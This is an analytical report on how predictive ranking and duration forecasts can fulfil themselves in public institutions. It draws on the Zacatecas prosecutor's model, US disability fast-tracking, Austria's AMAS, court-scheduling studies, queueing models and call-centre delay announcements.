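The value of the two lists also varies between units. For the unit that handles crimes without an identified suspect, the model was only modestly better than the simple baseline at finding files that would soon close. About 780 of the unit's 1,000 lowest-ranked files seemed to have passed the average time limit. A list of promising cases is of little use to that unit, but a warning before the limit expired might help.

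### What the planned trial can measure

The historical tests show that the model can pick out files that were going to close, but not whether listing a file helps to close it. Sobrino and colleagues designed a randomised trial to find out.

Each week for six weeks, the researchers would take the 600 files with the highest scores, choose 300 at random for prioritised review, and leave the other 300 to the normal process. They would not tell prosecutors which group a file was in. Each file could enter the trial only once, so the final groups would have about 1,800 files each. The researchers would follow every file for six months and compare how many closed in each group and how quickly.

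The files at the top leave little room for improvement. If about 220 of the top 300 would close without any help, the list can add at most 80 closures for every 300 files, although it may also speed up the other 220. Assuming that roughly 70 per cent of the unlisted group closes, a trial of this size should reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, or some 75 files out of 1,800, but could easily miss a smaller one. Because the same staff handle both groups, any gain for the listed files might also come partly at the expense of the unlisted ones.

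The trial should also report how each file ended. If listed files closed more often only because staff shelved them sooner, the office would have a smaller backlog, but the people who reported those crimes would gain little beyond an earlier answer. If more files ended in a settlement, or went to a unit that then solved them, the argument for the list would be much stronger.

The trial could also measure the feedback loop directly if the researchers rescored the files still open after four or eight weeks and counted the closed ones separately. The two groups should have similar scores at the start because files are assigned to them at random. If the listed files later had higher scores than the unlisted ones, and had not closed at a higher rate, then being on the list would have raised their later forecasts. The office already logs the events needed for this comparison.

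However, the trial would reveal nothing about files outside the top 600, which are most at risk of neglect. Six weeks of lists also would not show what happens after several rounds of retraining. The paper calls the trial planned in one place and "ongoing" in another, and the team had published no results by early December 2026.

### Fast decisions for strong disability claims

The US Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability, has been putting likely successes first for much longer. Its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* describes a model that screens new applications for those that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. The agency can approve some of these claims in days instead of months. The scheme began in six north-eastern states in August 2006, and the agency's *Disability Projects* gave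 October 2007 to March 2008 as the period for extending it nationally.

According to staff instructions in the Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model selects cases in which the claimant has a high probability of being disabled, the evidence is easy to obtain, and the office can process the case quickly. It selects them when a local field office sends the electronic file to the service that decides disability claims.

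The forecast that a claim will be decided quickly is partly self-fulfilling, because the agency puts the claim on a fast track. The forecast that it will succeed is less so, because the claimant still has to meet the same medical standard, and an examiner can check the records against it. An examiner who knows that the model picked a claim might read a doubtful record more generously, but this has not been established.

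An applicant the model doesn't select still gets a decision. The strongest claims go first, which delays the others only a little if the strong claims need little work. But a very ill applicant whose records are scattered among several clinics may still wait longer than an equally ill one with a regular doctor. The Social Security Administration has looked into possible unfairness of this general kind. It hired the research firm Abt Associates for its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* to study whether the process disadvantaged applicants by characteristics such as race, sex or age.

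### Austria's plan to put the middle group first

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model, known as AMAS, that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the middle group was to receive the most support. Advisers would still decide what support each jobseeker got, including places on expensive training courses.

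The reasoning was that people with good prospects would probably find a job anyway, and people with very poor prospects might not find one even with a course. But the plan could have made low scores come true. Someone in the bottom group who got less training would be less likely to find work, and later records would confirm the low score. In the middle group, people whose training succeeded would have done better than the model predicted.

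The dispute over AMAS was largely about how much the score would influence advisers. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its national launch, saying that it lacked a legal basis and involved prohibited profiling. According to a ministry's reply to the Austrian Parliament, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, and the authority appealed. In December 2023 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), sent the case back. According to its judgment, the AMS had intended to make advisers use the model from 1 January 2021.

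On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that the system was not a prohibited form of automated decision-making, because advisers kept full power to decide and could use other information to override the model. The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

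The AMS won too late to save the project. The ban had also covered storing data, so the AMS had deleted nearly everything it had built, at a cost of about 2.5 million euros. According to VOL.AT, AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the service would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

The court settled who would have had the power to decide, but not how often a busy adviser would have disagreed with the score. Nobody could measure that at scale because the national launch never happened. Researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences concluded that the algorithm had far-reaching consequences for jobseekers and staff, even though the AMS had meant it only as an additional aid. They recommended that people have a right to see and challenge their results. The Zacatecas researchers rely on the same argument about discretion as the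 AMS, but they plan to test what the list changes.

### When it makes sense to help the likeliest first

In some offices, starting with the easiest work helps almost everyone. If one file needs a day's work and another needs five, and the short one is done first, the files close after one day and six days, an average of three and a half. If the long one is done first, they close after five and six days, an average of five and a half. Doing the short file first closes it five days sooner and delays the long one by one day.

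That argument depends on how much work a file needs, which the Zacatecas model doesn't predict. A file may have an 80 per cent chance of closing because it needs only a signature, or because a colleague is already doing a lot of work on it. An office that wants more closures also has to know how much its attention would raise each file's chance of closing. The figures below are invented.

| Type of file | Close without extra attention, per 100 | Close with extra attention, per 100 | Gain |
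|---|---|---|---|
| Active and nearly finished | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Stalled but workable | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Little usable evidence | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A list ranked by the chance of closing would put the active files first, and its forecasts would be accurate. But reviewing 100 stalled files would produce 25 extra closures, compared with five from reviewing 100 active ones. The Austrian plan assumed a pattern like this, with the largest gains in the middle. An office can test whether it fits this pattern by giving extra attention to randomly chosen files at every level of the ranking.

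Sometimes the test will support concentrating on the most promising cases. It did in Kent, where full investigation solved almost none of the minor crimes that the police tool would have screened out. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the files below the cut-off in Zacatecas.

The harm from a low rank also depends on whether staff eventually get to the file. A disability claimant outside the fast track waits longer but should still get an answer. In Zacatecas, far more files come in each month than the office closes or settles, so staff may never reach the bottom of the list. Meanwhile, witnesses forget and legal time limits run out. Putting some files first can then amount to abandoning others, even if nobody decides to do so. The office could prevent some of this by reserving part of each week for the files that have gone longest without attention, or by requiring someone to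 review every file well before its time limit.

Speed of closure may also be the wrong thing to rank by. The same university and prosecutor's office have built another model, which ranks women who have reported gender violence by their risk of suffering it again. A woman in serious danger may have a complicated case that will not close soon, so she could be near the top of the risk ranking and far down the ranking by speed of closure. Fuentes (2026), in *De identificar un caso a la "antigua" a detectar hasta a 25*, reports that a prosecutor's office can receive up to 500 new files in a week, of which 55 to 65 go to the gender unit.

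If staff act on a woman's high risk score and protect her, the forecast of further violence should turn out wrong. That is the purpose of the model, but the records used to retrain it will then show a woman with many warning signs who suffered no further violence. A model fitted to those records could give the next woman with the same signs a lower score. To avoid this, the office has to record what protection each woman received and account for it when fitting the next model.

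## Does the schedule itself decide how long a case takes?

A forecast that a case will be slow can be self-fulfilling only if scheduling the case late, or giving it less of a judge's attention, makes it slower. Otherwise, a wrong forecast would mislead people but would not delay anyone. Researchers have measured the effects of scheduling changes in several courts. The changes were new working methods and deadlines, not prediction software, although judges in Rome did base their schedules on their own estimates.

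### Too many open cases

*Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010) describes a worker with two jobs that need ten days each. If she alternates between them daily, she finishes one on day 19 and the other on day 20, an average of 19.5 days. If she completes one before starting the other, she finishes on days 10 and 20, an average of 15. The first job ends nine days sooner, with no extra effort and no delay to the second.

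They call this alternation "task juggling" and prove a more general result for judges who give each open case one hearing in turn. If such a judge starts opening new cases sooner, no case finishes earlier and some finish later. The judge spends hearings on the new cases that would have gone to cases closer to the end, but the new cases don't finish sooner because they still have to wait their turn. Judges may juggle anyway because the parties in each case press for it to move forward.

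When cases differ in length, hearing the shortest first keeps the average time to finish down, as the earlier example of two files showed, but the judge has to forecast how many hearings each case still needs. If one case needs five hearings and another needs ten, with one hearing a day, doing the short case first finishes them on days 5 and 15. Suppose the judge wrongly expects the short case to take 15 days and therefore hears the long one first. The short case then ends on day 15. Its end date in the court's records would match the forecast, so the judge could discover the mistake only by checking how many hearings the case took.

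The three economists tested their theory on 58,280 cases filed at Milan's labour court between 2000 and 2005. Each morning the court lists its judges alphabetically from a randomly drawn letter and hands out the day's cases in that order, so judges receive similar mixes of work. Among the 21 judges in the comparison, the slowest received 120 new cases a quarter, had 275 open at a time, and took an average of 398 days to finish one. The fastest received 105 new cases a quarter, had 116 open at a time, and took an average of 178 days. Across all the judges, the correlation between open cases and duration was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of hearings a judge held each quarter, a rough measure of effort, had almost no correlation with duration.

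The 0.93 figure does not by itself show that juggling causes delay, because a judge who is slow for any reason will accumulate open cases. To test for causation, Coviello and colleagues used a rule that judges must hold the first hearing within 60 days of filing. The lottery sometimes left a judge with an unusually large share of cases reaching that limit, so the judge had to open more of them at once. Judges under this pressure took longer to finish similar sets of cases. A rule requiring early first hearings can therefore make cases take longer to finish.

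The published version of the research, *The inefficiency of worker time use* (Ichino, Persico and Coviello, 2015), again relied on the lottery and allowed for lasting differences between judges. *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) summarises the Milan estimate as a 2 per cent increase in case duration for every 1 per cent increase in juggling.

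### Booking all the hearings at the start

Some Italian judges dismissed the Milan findings, saying they could not possibly work on fewer cases at once. In January 2011, six judges at Rome's labour appeal court began trying to do so. Cases there needed an average of 2.3 hearings of about 20 minutes each, or about 45 minutes in front of a judge, but the median case took 1.78 years. Judges had been booking one hearing at a time in the next free slot at the end of the calendar, so they usually returned to a case after about nine months, having seen hundreds of others in between.

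Under the new method, a judge estimated how many hearings a new case would need, usually two to four, and booked them all at once. The hearings were at least six weeks apart so that lawyers could prepare. Bray and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change among the six judges with the change over the same period among 44 judges who kept the old method. The new method shortened the average case by an estimated 111 days, or 12 per cent. It also made each hearing about five percentage points more likely to end the case, which amounted to about 88 extra completed cases per judge. The six judges were not working harder, since their hearings became slightly less frequent relative to those of the other judges.

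The 12 per cent gain is relative to a worsening trend. The average wait for each hearing rose from 264 to 336 days among the 44 judges and from 333 to 356 days among the six. The estimate therefore assumes that the six would otherwise have slowed as much as the rest, which is plausible because the two groups had followed similar trends for the previous five years. But the six were not chosen at random, because the president of their division had volunteered it. To test the result, the researchers randomly reassigned judges to form 10,000 imaginary treatment groups. Only 14 showed a stronger effect on both waiting times and the chance that a hearing ended the case, although the number rose to 368 in a version that allowed for fixed differences between judges and months.

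According to the World Bank, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura, which governs Italy's judges, later listed working on few cases at a time among its best practices. Gains could be larger in other courts. *Service Operations for Justice-On-Time*, by Bakshi, Kim and Randhawa, uses a simulation based on the Supreme Court of India to examine how the court divides its time between cases awaiting admission and those already admitted. A better division could reduce the expected delay by as much as 65 per cent, but no court has tested that figure.

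### Fixed dates and deadlines

The US Congress tried to speed up federal civil cases with the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990. Ten pilot districts had to adopt practices such as earlier involvement by judges and tighter control of discovery, the stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996) evaluated the programme for the research organisation RAND in *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*, using more than 12,000 cases from the pilot districts and ten comparison districts. The programme had little effect on how long cases took or what they cost. Most judges said they managed cases the same way as before.

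But judges' habits varied widely, so the RAND team could compare individual practices. Cases that a judge began managing within six months of filing had a median duration about 1.5 months shorter. If the judge also set the trial date early, the median fell by another 1.5 to 2 months. Reducing the time allowed for discovery from six months to four shortened cases by about 1.5 months. Together, these practices could shorten cases by four to five months, or about 30 per cent of the median for cases that last at least nine months.

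Early management made cases more expensive. Lawyers spent a median of 95 hours on these cases, compared with 60 on others, and the median cost per litigant was $12,000 instead of $9,000. Lawyers seem to have done much the same work over a shorter period, with extra meetings and paperwork. Some began discovery because a cut-off was approaching, in cases that might otherwise have settled. A shorter discovery period saved 17 hours, enough that combining it with early management did not significantly increase costs.

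These results are weaker evidence than the Milan lottery, because judges chose which cases to manage early. A judge may fix a trial date sooner when a case looks straightforward, so the early date would appear to speed up a case that would have been quick anyway. Statistical adjustment can account for differences recorded in the data, but not for a judge's hunch. Kakalik and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on what other courts could expect. The finding also concerns how early in a case the judge fixed the date, not how soon the trial took place.

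The Act's requirement for a public report every six months on how many old cases each judge had does appear to have worked. The total number of pending cases rose, but the number pending for more than three years fell by about 25 per cent, according to a summary that Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (2000) published under the same title. The reports drew attention to the cases that a ranking by likely speed would put near the bottom. There was no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes.

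Senegal provides better evidence on deadlines. A 2013 decree gave judges four months to complete the pre-trial stage of civil and commercial cases, in which the parties assemble their evidence. The main court in Dakar introduced the deadline in six chambers at different times between November 2013 and March 2014, so Kondylis and Stein (2021), in *The Speed of Justice*, could check whether cases in each chamber sped up when its own deadline took effect. After the deadlines took effect, the pre-trial stage was 46.1 days shorter, from an average of 157, and the share of cases finishing it within four months rose by 23.9 percentage points, from 48.7 per cent. The monthly revenue of the businesses involved fell by an estimated 3.2 to 5 per cent for every 100 days a case spent in pre-trial.

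The decree set a deadline, but it also allowed judges to reject a poorly documented case at its first hearing, and such rejections rose by 16.9 percentage points. If these cases would otherwise have taken the average 157 days, and now took almost none, rejections alone would explain about 27 of the 46 days. This rough calculation suggests that the deadline may explain much less than the full reduction. Judges also sent more cases straight to the decision stage, held fewer hearings and were 48 per cent more likely to grant an adjournment on strict terms, warning the parties that the next hearing would be the last.

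The largest measured reduction comes from Israel. For *Alleviating Court Congestion* (2023), Azaria, Ronen and Shamir worked with the Jerusalem District Court to reorganise one part of its process, using operations management methods and no additional resources. That part became 46.1 per cent shorter. Because the changes targeted only one part of the process, the researchers could use the structure of the process to separate the effect of the reorganisation from other changes over time, instead of comparing Jerusalem with another court as in the usual difference-in-differences design.

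Comparing stages within one court avoids having to find a similar court elsewhere, but it is vulnerable to displacement, in which one stage speeds up because time is diverted from another. Suppose two stages take ten months each, and after a reform the first takes seven months and the second takes twelve. The whole case is one month shorter, but subtracting the second stage's change from the first's gives a gain of five months. This example is not evidence that displacement happened in Jerusalem. In Dakar, Kondylis and Stein looked for displacement from pre-trial work to the decision stage and found no sign of it, since judges reached decisions as quickly as before.

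### Does a faster schedule cut waiting or work?

In Rome, a case's 45 minutes of hearings were spread over most of two years. Even allowing for the time that lawyers need to prepare and judges need to write, a court like that can cut a lot of waiting without cutting any work. Holding the hearings closer together can also reduce the work. The Roman judges said they then forgot less about each case, and so did not have to relearn it from their notes.

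Quicker decisions could still be worse ones, and most of the studies used appeals to check. In Milan, working on fewer cases at once did not lead to more appeals, and slower judges tended to have a higher share of their decisions appealed. In Rome, the appeal rate among the six judges fell by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points relative to their colleagues, depending on the statistical adjustments, which is a large change given that only 8.7 per cent of their cases led to an appeal. In Jerusalem, researchers found no adverse effect on appeals either.

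Appeals are a crude measure of quality, because someone who has lost unfairly may have no money left to appeal. Kondylis and Stein therefore also examined the decisions. After the Senegalese decree, judges gave reasons of similar length, cited as many legal articles as before, and were no more likely to find the evidence incomplete. These findings don't rule out harm to the people whose cases the judges rejected at the first hearing.

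A different kind of reform shows that judges sometimes have less time than they could use. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (2020) examines a pilot that began in Israel in 2012, when senior registrars started holding evening hearings in two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. The choice depended on the location of the court buildings, so it should have been unrelated to the cases. With fewer cases to handle, judges in those two districts heard witnesses more often, wrote fuller opinions and decided more cases on their merits. Plaintiffs also became more likely to win outright.

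A court that uses forecasts to allocate judges' time can move hearings closer together, which mostly removes waiting. If it instead gives fewer hours to cases forecast to be slow, it may change who wins them as well as when they end.

### Does a generous estimate lengthen a case?

People often use all the time they have, so a long estimate might slow a case even if the court could hear it sooner. The RAND figures on discovery are the closest evidence. Lawyers who had six months for discovery instead of four spent about 17 more hours on a case, and the case lasted about six weeks longer, yet they were no more satisfied with how the court had managed it. That looks like work expanding to fill the time, but judges chose the deadlines and may have allowed longer for cases that needed it.

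A deadline could slow down quick cases if people began to treat it as the normal duration, so a case that used to take two months might take closer to four. Kondylis and Stein found no such slowdown in Dakar, where both quick and slow cases became shorter. In the Peruvian experiment, showing legal analysts a suggested completion date also modestly increased the share of cases they finished on time.

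A forecast on its own probably has less influence than either of these, because nobody has to explain why a case took longer than a model predicted. Its influence grows once the court uses it to set a trial date, a discovery period or a number of reserved days. Defendants and lawyers may then also adjust to the expected delay, which can shorten or lengthen the queue.

Underestimating the number of hearings a case needs can also lengthen it. The Roman judges preferred to book too few hearings rather than too many, which would have left them with empty slots. If a case needed another hearing, they added it at the end of the calendar, as they had under the old method. A case booked for two hearings that needed a third could therefore wait months for it.

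Booking too few hearings affects different people than booking too many. If a case needs three hearings, the people in it wait when the judge books only two, while booking four takes up a slot that someone else could have used. English courts face a similar problem when they estimate the length of a trial. A court that checks only its average error could miss both mistakes, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

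### From schedules back to forecasts

A duration forecast can fulfil itself only if it changes the schedule and the schedule changes the duration. The evidence from Italy, Senegal and Jerusalem establishes that courts can substantially change how long cases take by how they organise them. The same evidence is much weaker on whether a forecast would lead courts to do so.

In the American programme, six of the ten pilot districts planned to sort new cases into tracks, such as standard and complex, and manage each track differently. Only one did so for a substantial number of cases. Judges and lawyers explained that there was often too little information at filing to predict the right track, and that judges preferred to tailor their approach to each case. A modern model might sort cases more accurately, and would certainly do it with less effort, but judges could still ignore it.

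In the earlier waiting-time examples, the strength of the feedback was the number of days each extra day in the forecast added to the wait. A court could estimate this for its own cases by measuring how much the forecast moves the trial date and how much the trial date changes the length of the case. Suppose adding ten days to a forecast leads the court to set the trial five days later, and this makes the case last four days longer. Each extra day in the forecast then adds 0.4 of a day to the case. The existing studies do not measure either effect separately. The six Roman judges came closest to using forecasts, but Bray and colleagues measured the effect of the whole method, which combined estimating the hearings with booking them close together. To isolate the effect of the estimates, a court would have to vary them between similar cases.

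In the Milan figures, judges with similar work differed by up to 220 days, which also suggests how wrong a model could be if it treated a court's habits as features of its cases. If a slow judge's case got a long forecast, and the court assumed the case was complex and so gave it a late date, the court would add a second delay to the one the judge was already causing.

Courts could reduce this risk by forecasting the work a case needs, such as the number of hearings or hours, separately from the time it will spend waiting. A late date can add months to a case without adding much work. The two can't be separated perfectly, because delay can create work. In six of the eight types of case in Rome, a longer gap since the last hearing made the next one less likely to finish the case. But a court that recorded both work and waiting time could see whether a case with a long forecast had needed many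 hearings or had waited a long time for a few.

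## What happens to a queue when people react to the expected wait?

A court's waiting times depend on how many cases people bring as well as how well it schedules hearings. If people bring fewer cases when they expect a long wait, a published forecast can change the queue even if no official acts on it. The forecast may also affect when people already in the queue settle or give up.

### Why waits climb near full capacity

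A court's arrival rate is the number of new cases it receives in a year. Its capacity is the number it could finish in a year if it never ran out of work, and its utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time W from filing to finish, in years, is:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The model has one judge, who takes cases in the order they arrive and finishes each before starting the next. Cases arrive at random, and some need much more work than others. For a judge who can finish 100 cases a year, the formula gives these averages:

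| Filings a year | Utilisation | Average time from filing to finish | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 7 days | 1 |
| 80 | 80% | 18 days | 4 |
| 90 | 90% | 37 days | 9 |
| 95 | 95% | 73 days | 19 |
| 99 | 99% | 365 days | 99 |

Going from 80 filings a year to 90 adds about 18 days to the wait, but going from 95 to 99 adds 292. Waits climb this steeply because cases arrive unevenly, and a judge with nothing to do one week can't save the time for a busier one. Suppose ten extra cases arrive together. A judge who gets 80 new cases a year has room for 20 more and clears the extra ones in about six months, while a judge who gets 95 has room for only five more and needs about two years.

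In a busy court, even a small reaction to the expected wait can change the actual wait substantially. If two of the 95 claimants stayed away, the average wait would fall from 73 days to 52.

Real courts don't meet most of the model's assumptions. Judges work on many cases at once, as in Milan, and give some of them priority. Lawyers need time to prepare even when the judge is free. Judges who share one list can also work closer to full capacity than a single judge before waits become long, because a case can go to whoever is available. The formula therefore can't predict the wait in a particular court, although in most queues with uneven arrivals, waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

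The formula also describes a long-run average, which a busy court may take years to reach. If arrivals equal or exceed capacity, as they do at the prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, no such average exists and the backlog grows until something changes.

### When filings depend on the wait

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge can finish 100 cases a year and people file 105 − 50W cases a year. With no wait, 105 people a year would sue, and each extra tenth of a year of waiting deters five of them. Putting this rule into the formula gives 50W² − 5W − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.2 years, or 73 days. At that wait, 95 people a year sue and ten do something else.

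The court then hires an assistant, which raises the judge's capacity to 105 cases a year. If filings stayed at 95, the wait would halve to 0.1 years, or about 37 days. But the shorter wait attracts more cases, and the wait settles at about 0.141 years, or 52 days, with nearly 98 filings a year. The extra filings cancel about 41 per cent of the improvement. The court still finishes about three more cases a year than before, and the average case ends 21 days sooner.

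If people were ten times as sensitive to the wait, the extra capacity would shorten it only from 0.2 years to about 0.19. In this model, extra cases can cancel nearly all of the improvement but never all of it, because they come only if the wait has fallen.

So far people have responded to the actual wait. If they respond to a published forecast instead, the queue may never settle. Suppose the court has the higher capacity and always publishes the most recent wait as its forecast. It first publishes the old wait of 0.2 years, which keeps filings at 95, so the wait falls to 0.1. It then publishes 0.1, filings rise to 100, and the wait returns to 0.2. The forecasts keep alternating between these two values, although a forecast of 0.141 would have been accurate.

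The court can avoid this by publishing the average of its last forecast and the wait that followed. Starting from 0.2, it would publish 0.15 and then 0.142, which is almost exactly right. With the original capacity of 100, simple updating would work even worse, because the wait is more sensitive to filings and a small error would grow with every round. These calculations assume that each forecast stays in place until the queue settles. A real court would probably update sooner, while reactions to earlier forecasts were still changing the queue.

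### What callers do when they hear the expected wait

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in call centres, many of which tell callers how long they can expect to wait. Armony, Shimkin and Whitt (2009), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements in Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, modelled a centre that gets more calls than it can answer and can't quickly add staff. Callers can't see the queue. When they hear the estimate, some hang up at once, and others stay but may hang up later. These departures shorten the queue, so the estimate will be too long unless the centre has allowed for them. In their model, an equilibrium is an announced wait that equals the wait it produces, which makes it a self-consistent forecast.

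In the paper's main example, 140 calls arrive in the time it takes 100 agents to handle one call each. The queue settles when enough callers give up that the agents can serve the rest. Without an announcement, the share of callers prepared to wait for a time w, measured in average call lengths, is e^(−w), so the queue settles when 1.4 × e^(−w) = 1, which gives a wait of 0.336. With an accurate announcement, that share falls to e^(−1.5w), and the wait falls to 0.224. If a call lasts five minutes on average, callers who get through wait 67 seconds instead of 101.

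The agents serve no more people than before. About 40 of every 140 callers still give up, but 28 of those 40 now do so immediately instead of after waiting on hold. Armony and colleagues hope that these callers will try again at a quieter time, though their model doesn't include repeat calls.

Suppose the centre announced the old wait of 101 seconds. According to the same formulas, so many callers would hang up that the rest would hardly wait. If the centre then announced a wait of zero, nobody would hang up at once and the wait would jump to 202 seconds. Armony and colleagues found that such swings can occur even if there is only one equilibrium, and that a centre can usually prevent them by moving its announcement only part of the way towards each new result. Averaging prevented similar swings in the court example above.

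They also tested telling each caller how long the last person to reach an agent had waited, which needs no forecasting model. In simulations of the same example, this announcement's average error was about half that of a single fixed announcement, because it followed short-term changes in the queue. A court could similarly publish how long its most recently finished case took. But that case might have joined the queue two years earlier, when the court had a different number of judges and a different backlog.

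More than one announced wait can be correct. A long announced wait may drive away the impatient callers and leave people who give up more slowly, which keeps the wait long. Armony and colleagues built an example in which announced waits of 0.067, 0.193 and 0.224 call lengths all came true. They suggest the manager would presumably choose the shortest.

Armony and colleagues assumed how callers react instead of using data on real callers. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* examines records from a centre with two priority classes and finds that the announcements affected when callers hung up. A model fitted to those records implies that callers leave earlier when they hear of a longer wait, and that less patient callers react more strongly. It also implies that the reaction depends on how busy the centre is when they call.

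Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2017), in *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?*, found less clear evidence at another centre. Their first test, which assumed little about how callers make decisions, was inconclusive about whether announcements changed callers' behaviour at all. They then fitted a fuller model, in which callers minded each minute less when the announcement went with a longer wait. This may help explain the ambiguity, since callers who hear of a long wait face more minutes but mind each one less, perhaps because they have time to do something else. If litigants are similar, a long forecast will discourage fewer of them than its length alone would suggest.

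### What carries over to courts

Someone deciding whether to sue is in roughly the same position as a caller who has just heard the estimated wait. They can accept an offer, go to arbitration, try another court or drop the matter. If enough people do so because the predicted wait is long, later waits will be shorter than the court predicted.

A defendant gives up much more by leaving a court's queue than a caller does by hanging up. A civil defendant can end the case by paying an amount the claimant will accept, and a criminal defendant can do so by pleading guilty.

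Some defendants would also rather wait, unlike callers to a call centre, who all want the wait to end. A company that expects to lose keeps its money for longer if the case is delayed, and in the meantime the claimant may run short of money and settle for less. George and Guthrie (2004), in *Induced Litigation*, note that wealthy defendants' power to impose delays may help explain why people are reluctant to sue them. If a forecast of a long wait encourages such a defendant to refuse a reasonable offer, the case stays in the queue and the forecast becomes a little more likely to come true.

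Callers hear the estimate themselves, but George and Guthrie think few plaintiffs know how long their case will wait and that most rely on their lawyers to tell them. Someone without a lawyer could therefore learn more from a published forecast than a lawyer who appears in the same court every week, and might also be the person it most easily discourages. Both points are inferences, because the court research below examines reactions to actual delays and reforms, not to published forecasts.

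Court waits also respond much more slowly than call-centre waits. A caller who hangs up shortens the queue immediately, but someone who decides not to sue saves the court time only when the case would have come up, perhaps two years later. If the court keeps publishing long waits until then, it will continue to discourage people after enough have already stayed away. The wait could then fall well below the forecast, and a new, shorter forecast could bring a rush of cases.

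### Do faster courts attract more cases?

In the early 1970s the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that delay makes a settlement more likely because it reduces the present value of what a claimant could win at trial. George Priest argued in 1989 that a backlog is an equilibrium. When a court gets faster, more people use it, until the wait is long enough to discourage others. Reforms would therefore reduce delay only for a while. Under this court congestion hypothesis, extra demand may cancel most or all of the benefit of a faster court.

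The extra demand could come from more people suing or from fewer plaintiffs agreeing to settle. George and Guthrie add that cases could move from slower courts or mediation, and that lawyers might file more motions in their existing cases.

George and Guthrie base their argument on roads. When a government widens a busy road, driving becomes quicker and more people drive. According to a summary they cite, before-and-after studies generally found that a 1 per cent increase in road capacity led to 0.5 to 1 per cent more miles driven in the long run. They acknowledge that it is hard in these studies to separate the effect of a new road from the effect of the population growth that led the government to build it.

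The worked example above assumes that people's willingness to sue at any given wait never changes, so the wait always ends up shorter than before the expansion. George and Guthrie argue that this willingness could grow as people get used to a faster court. Businesses might, for instance, spend less effort negotiating contracts because they could more easily sue over them later. The wait could then end up longer than it was before the expansion. This is possible, but George and Guthrie offer no court data to show that it has happened.

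Spurr (1997), in *The Duration of Litigation*, studied a Michigan court where a judge stepped in early in each case and set a timetable for its main events, and found some evidence that this led to earlier settlements. Spurr (2000), in *The duration of personal injury litigation*, tested how people responded to a delay-reduction programme. Cases settled sooner, and those that went to trial reached verdicts sooner. The share of cases going to trial did not rise, which counts against the idea that a faster court makes people less willing to settle. But there was strong evidence that people filed more cases in that court each year.

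These results fit a partial version of the hypothesis, since people brought more cases but the court was still faster over the period Spurr studied. They don't show how much of the improvement would have lasted, because extra filings take time to build up into a queue. Some of the new cases may also have come from other courts. If so, the increase at this court overstates the overall growth in litigation, and the other courts would have become less busy.

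Besides changing the speed of cases, the programme had judges take charge of them early, which may have attracted some claimants in a way that a forecast of a short wait would not have.

More filings can be a good result. George and Guthrie contrast scholars who think Americans sue too much with others who think many people with good claims never bring them. They propose expanding both the courts and alternatives such as mediation, so that people can bring their disputes without all joining the same queue. In the worked example, the three extra cases a year lengthen the wait, but they are a benefit if the claims are sound and the people would otherwise have gone without a remedy.

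### Do slower courts bring earlier settlements?

Most civil cases never reach a verdict, so a forecast of the trial date matters largely because it affects settlement. A forecast of a long wait could delay settlement or hasten it.

A long forecast could cause delay because people often settle under the pressure of an approaching trial. In the Michigan research, Spurr found that a case became more likely to settle as its trial got closer, which economists call the deadline effect. Settlement was also more likely once both sides had finished exchanging evidence, and especially after a settlement conference. A dispute that would settle a month before trial, whatever the date, settles six months later if the court moves the trial from next March to next September. The long forecast then comes true even though no trial takes place.

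On the other hand, a distant trial means more months of legal costs and uncertainty. Zhou (2010) models this in *The Timing of Out-of-Court Settlements Revisited*, where the defendant knows how strong the case is and the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes a series of offers and pays a cost in every round. The defendants most at fault accept early because they would probably lose at trial, while the others hold out for a lower offer. A more distant trial means more rounds of costs, which gives the plaintiff more reason to make a low offer that the defendant will accept soon.

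Zhou's paper tests this on 54,760 injury claims that insurers in Texas paid between August 2003 and the end of 2008. Claims settled sooner where trial courts were slower. A 10 per cent longer court delay was associated with a roughly 2 per cent higher chance that an unsettled claim would settle in any given month. The pattern reversed after about 50 months, when claims still open were less likely to settle where courts were slower.

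Zhou compared districts and years with different delays, but they may also have differed in other ways. In earlier research that Zhou describes, Daniel Kessler found that car accident cases settled more slowly where courts were slower, while Gary Fournier and Thomas Zuehlke found the opposite in a wider range of disputes. The deadline effect and the burden of waiting could both be real, and which is stronger may depend on the kind of case.

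Many American states add interest to damages for the time before judgment, partly so that defendants don't profit by delaying payment. But in Zhou's data, higher interest rates were associated with later settlements. A likely reason is that interest also increases what the plaintiff can win at trial, which makes the plaintiff less willing to settle early.

*Justice Delayed is Justice Denied* (Honryo, Takahashi and Takahashi, 2021) examines what happened to malpractice claims against doctors when foreclosures suddenly made some courts busier. During the American foreclosure crisis of 2007 to 2010, lenders in Florida had to sue before they could seize a home, while lenders in California and Michigan could do so without going to court. New property lawsuits in Florida's circuit courts rose from 4,300 in April 2007 to 39,000 in March 2010. These cases had nothing to do with medical negligence,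 but they took up the same judges' time. The paper therefore compares malpractice claims in the three states, looking only at deaths and permanent major injuries.
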